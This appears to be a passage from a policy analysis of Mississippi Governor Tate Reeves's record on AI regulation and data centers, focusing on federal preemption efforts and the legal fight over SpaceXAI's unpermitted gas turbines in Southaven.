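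Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company offering the same AI model everywhere should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this more easily than small ones. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI industry had lobbied for uniform, light-touch rules. Some supporters also feared that strict rules in California would slow American companies competing with China. A supporter quoted in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal said that the moratorium would leave general laws on privacy and children's online safety in force. Tennessee's attorney general objected that the moratorium's definitions were too broad.

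Seventeen Republican governors (2025) defended state AI laws in a June 27 letter to congressional leaders. They supported the rest of the budget bill and President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but argued that the moratorium would block existing state protections. Arkansas, for example, had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to disclose when customers were dealing with AI. Under the moratorium, people would have had to wait for federal rules that did not exist. The governors also objected that Congress was making such a large change without proper public debate.

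The governors had the better argument about this proposal. Conflicting state laws are a good reason for Congress to write a national standard, but the moratorium did not contain one. Its link to broadband money would also have affected states unevenly. Critics pointed out that California, with a budget of about $327 billion, could afford to give up $1.9 billion for broadband. A poorer state like Mississippi would have found such money much harder to refuse.

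Reeves did not sign the letter, though the governors of all four neighboring states did. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium. His absence from the letter does not show that he supported the moratorium, since governors may decline to sign for many reasons, including reluctance to criticize a president of their own party. Mike Braun, the Republican governor of Indiana, did not sign either, but in November 2026 he joined three other governors in urging Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws.

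### Trump's order against state AI laws

Trump returned to the issue with Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president generally cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so this order relies on lawsuits and pressure. It creates a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and directs the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers "onerous." States with such laws may lose some broadband funding. The order also calls for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

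Many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators opposed Trump's AI preemption plan before he signed it as an order, according to Pluribus News' *Trump’s AI preemption push sparks GOP outcry in states*. Reeves's view of the order is unclear.

The federal order probably threatens little of what Reeves has signed. The 2024 law on sexual images of children fits the exception for child safety, while Executive Order 1584 and the task force's chatbot proposal concern the state's own use of AI. The election deepfake law is at greater risk because it fits none of the named exceptions. In January 2026 the attorney general's office would not yet say whether any state law was at risk, since the Commerce Department had not published its list.

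Trump's order could also affect Mississippi indirectly. The state has no AI law for consumers, so it relies on its general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which Mississippi courts interpret by looking to the Federal Trade Commission. The order directs the commission to issue a policy on how the federal ban on such practices applies to AI. A narrow policy could therefore weaken Mississippi's main protection against deceptive AI products, even if state law stays the same.

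### The governors' principles of November 2026

By fall 2026 some governors wanted more from Washington than the freedom to regulate AI. In October Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and chair of the National Governors Association, began forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI. He argued that governors could not "just sit on our hands" while the federal government did so little, according to ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026).

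The group published its principles on November 22. They would make the federal government responsible for national and international risks from AI development, while states could still protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use AI. They also include help for workers, safeguards based on credible evidence of risk, and rules that do not favor large companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that developers would face independent safety reviews of advanced models and have to report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

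The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) lists Moore, Braun, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah as the group's leaders. Moore had said other governors from both parties planned to participate, but it is unclear whether Reeves did or whether he endorses the result.

His record fits parts of the principles, especially the emphasis on preparing workers. Mississippi has nothing like the proposed safety reviews or incident reports, but under the principles the risks of developing AI are mainly a federal responsibility. States would protect consumers, workers and children. So far, Reeves has signed AI protections for children but none specifically for consumers or workers.

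## His case for data centers and the dispute over Southaven

On January 8, 2026, Reeves announced that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would spend more than $20 billion on a data center in Southaven, a city just south of Memphis. He called it the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history. The company's nearby power plant is now the subject of a federal lawsuit, and Reeves has defended both the plant and the data center industry.

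### What SpaceXAI is building

xAI bought an existing building for the data center, which it calls MACROHARDRR. The state exempted the company from sales and use tax on computing equipment and software, and Southaven and DeSoto County agreed to take fees in place of property taxes, according to the Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026). Reeves promised "hundreds of permanent jobs" and thousands of indirect ones, SuperTalk Mississippi reported. Even with 999 permanent jobs, the most that "hundreds" could mean, the investment would be about $20 million per job, compared with $12.5 million at Amazon's Mississippi sites.

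SpaceXAI expected the Southaven data center that Reeves had promoted to open in February 2026, but it was still under construction in September, according to *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026). The company's Southaven power plant started running in 2025, over a year earlier. It supplies Colossus 2, a data center across the state line in Memphis where SpaceXAI trains its chatbot, Grok.

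Gaffney (2026) explained in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the company chose gas turbines because the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule. It brought in portable turbines instead of waiting for a conventional plant or a grid upgrade. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so waiting would have been expensive. By July 2026 the turbines had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to that of the state's largest power plants.

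Reeves offers companies this speed. In a May 2026 interview for *Area Development*, a magazine read by people who choose business sites, he discussed it as Mississippi's sharpest competitive edge (*First Person*, 2026). Musk thanked him in the January announcement for supporting construction "at warp speed."

### The turbines without air permits

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires a permit before anyone builds a major stationary source of pollution. For a plant like this one, "major" means it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The owner must install the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment before the state decides. Separate rules cover cars, trucks and other mobile sources.

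SpaceXAI wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality in July 2025 about using turbines mounted on trailers. The department replied on July 29 that the turbines were mobile sources and needed no permits, as long as each stayed portable and left within 12 months. The first three arrived on August 1.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed, warning in a January 2026 rule that exempting such machines "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all." Mississippi kept to its position, and Simon (2026) reported in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* that thermal images showed more than a dozen of the turbines still running without permits nearly two weeks after the rule.

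In March the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines. The NAACP (2026) objected that the state had held the hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven.

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued on April 14. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and its subsidiary MZX Tech of installing 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits. The NAACP estimates the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the threshold. Nitrogen oxides help form smog and can irritate the lungs.

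The NAACP answers the trailer argument by citing the federal standards for turbines. Under those standards, a turbine is stationary unless it propels itself or is meant to be propelled while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle so that it can be moved later. The plaintiffs also note that each machine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

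The NAACP's argument is stronger. Mobile sources have their own rules because they pollute as they travel, but a turbine that runs in one place for a year affects the same neighborhood the whole time, as a permanent one would. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the turbines until the company has permits, to require pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

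### Why the Justice Department stepped in

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good. It argued that the executive branch must control the enforcement of federal law, so private groups cannot sue over conduct that regulators have decided to allow. It also cited national security concerns, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work, Gaffney reported.

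Mississippi argued against the suit too, as Miller (2026) reported in *DOJ, Mississippi recast xAI pollution suit as fight over citizen enforcement*. Reeves wrote in a letter that the state had authorized the temporary turbines and determined that they were mobile sources exempt from the permit rules, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

The department's argument about enforcement is hard to reconcile with the law. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and for many violations it blocks them only if regulators are already pursuing the case in court. That right would mean little if regulators could end a suit by deciding not to act.

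### What the judge decided

Judge Debra M. Brown ruled on October 19 that the Justice Department could join the case but could not dismiss it on its own. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the act that would give the government that power, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent the NAACP.

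On October 30 Brown also refused SpaceXAI's request to dismiss the suit. The company had argued that it relied on the state's advice and that citizen suits under the act are unconstitutional. Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that Brown found the state had "fairly notified" the company of its view but that the court did not have to follow it. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted, and she rejected the constitutional argument.

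Neither ruling decides whether SpaceXAI broke the law. When considering a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP still has to prove them, including how much the turbines can emit. But the company's main defense now looks weak. Its reliance on the state's letter may do more to reduce a penalty than to show that it needed no permit.

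### The agreement to remove 69 turbines

On July 30, three months before that ruling, the state and MZX Tech agreed to a schedule for shutting down the temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69. According to the inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), 32 of them had arrived after the NAACP sued.

| Temporary turbines | Number | Must stop by |
|---|---|---|
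| Water injection, added August 2025 | 11 | August 18–28, 2026 |
| Water injection, added December 2025 | 2 | December 17, 2026 |
| Catalytic controls, added August 2025–January 2026 | 14 | December 31, 2026 |
| Water injection, added March–July 2026 | 42 | March 23–July 14, 2027 |

The company also agreed to add no more temporary turbines after July 15, to report every two weeks on those it had shut down, and to test emissions from the 14 with catalytic controls. In return, the state agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's permit rules, though this concession did not bind the federal court.

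The exemption had a 12-month limit, but the state let 13 turbines run longer, three of them by up to five months. This part of the deal had a reasonable excuse, because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines and the 13 have catalytic controls that the manufacturer says can meet the emission limits in the permanent plant's permit.

The other 55 turbines lack those controls. Most of them arrived after the state approved the permanent plant, and they may run well into 2027. Environmental groups objected that the deal allows another year of "illegal air pollution," according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*.

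### The neighbors and the company's reply

The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Gaffney compared the noise to a plane that is always taking off, and wrote that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon's children say the noise keeps them awake. She bought a house in the neighborhood for $79,000 about 11 years earlier and does not think the family could afford to move. A nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night, according to the NAACP's complaint. Residents have also complained of fumes, as News From The States reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

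The harm from the exhaust is harder to establish than the noise. Earthjustice says the enlarged plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but that figure is not a measurement of actual emissions. The NAACP says ozone in DeSoto County and Memphis already exceeded the federal standard. That is a good reason to require controls before adding a large new source, though it does not show that the turbines have made any particular person ill.

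SpaceXAI replies that the turbines are temporary. It told the Memphis Flyer that it would remove them all by July 2027 and replace them with a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant. By the end of August it had shut down 11, according to *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026). The schedule required that number and allowed the other 58 to keep running into December.

The permanent plant will have about a third less capacity than the temporary turbines had in July. But the company's data centers in the area are supposed to reach nearly 2 gigawatts once the Southaven building is complete, so they will need other sources of power.

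### Plans for more data centers

On September 1, Southaven's mayor and aldermen approved the company's design for a second data center in the city, of about 660,000 square feet, across from the power plant. The city gave MZX Tech the 51-acre site in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities. Alderman Charlie Hoots, who cast the only vote against the design, told Strebig that the city couldn't really refuse the offer, but he worried that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished."

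Hoots also wanted an ordinance on data centers. Southaven's zoning rules treat them as a kind of warehouse, although data centers, unlike warehouses, can need a power plant. Nearby Olive Branch had passed significant restrictions on data centers two weeks earlier.

In late October Musk announced two more data centers at the Southaven site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). SpaceX, which now owns the AI business, plans to build about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). That figure covers the whole company, so it does not show how much capacity is planned for Southaven.

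### The case Reeves made in Detroit

Reeves defended data centers at the Fortune 500 Innovation Forum in Detroit on November 17, arguing that Americans have lost sight of how much they depend on them. He asks large groups whether they have used their phones that day, particularly for directions, and tells those who have, "you have used a data center today" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Mississippi gov. says AI infrastructure messaging went sour*).

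Reeves is right that phone users rely on data centers, but this does not show how many more the country needs or where they should go. Mississippi already has 17 in operation, and people can use a data center hundreds of miles away. The need for maps and stored photographs also does not establish a need for Colossus 2, which trains a chatbot. Reeves would have to show that demand for AI justifies the new buildings and that Mississippi gains enough from hosting them.

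He also argued that some data centers protect the country. He cited the Southaven lawsuit and the positions of the Justice Department and the Pentagon, adding, "I take them at their word." A governor has good reason to defer to the Pentagon on what the military needs, but the Pentagon is also an xAI customer. It awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the Justice Department was trying to end the case. Even if Grok is vital to national security, that does not explain why the turbines powering it should run without permits or the best pollution controls. The security argument is more relevant to how quickly a court should shut them down.

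Reeves said there was "no doubt" that foreign adversaries were making a concerted effort, particularly on social media, to turn Americans against data centers, and that they had been relatively successful. Rogelberg noted that the theory's proponents have offered little evidence and that policy experts have dismissed it as scapegoating China. Ben Green of the University of Michigan suggested that anyone who doubts the opposition is genuine go to a town hall or city council meeting and see who is upset.

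Foreign accounts may well post about data centers, since they post about many things that divide Americans. But Reeves's claim would need evidence that those posts changed many people's minds, and Southaven's residents could hear the turbines for themselves.

Reeves said he takes constituents' objections seriously, and he proposed putting data centers in industrial parks to deal with noise and water use. Distance from homes reduces noise, but an industrial site does not guarantee that distance or a limit on noise. SpaceXAI put its turbines on a former power plant site near industrial parks, and neighbors still hear them indoors. The state would need to set a minimum distance or a noise limit. Moving a data center to an industrial park also does not reduce its water use, which depends mainly on its size and cooling method.

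Electricity bills are another common worry, despite Entergy's assurance that Amazon will cover its own added costs in Mississippi. Harress reported that Entergy officials in Louisiana have backed away from promises that customers would not pay for the power infrastructure behind another huge project. Mississippi's terms may prove more reliable, but customers have reason to want them enforced. SpaceXAI avoids part of this problem by generating its own power with turbines, but its neighbors have to live with the exhaust and noise.

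Two weeks before Reeves spoke, voters around the country opposed data center expansion in 52 of 53 ballot measures, by Fortune's count. *AI Data Centers Took a Beating in the Midterm Elections* (Levy, 2026) reports that the same elections brought in many Democrats who had promised to clamp down on AI data centers.

Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, so they are not a representative poll and do not show how Mississippians would vote. Still, it is hard to attribute such a lopsided result to foreign propaganda. The result is also consistent with what Reeves tells audiences about their phones, since people can rely on data centers and still vote against having one nearby. He is more likely to persuade them with enforceable limits on noise, pollution and costs than by reminding them that they use data centers.
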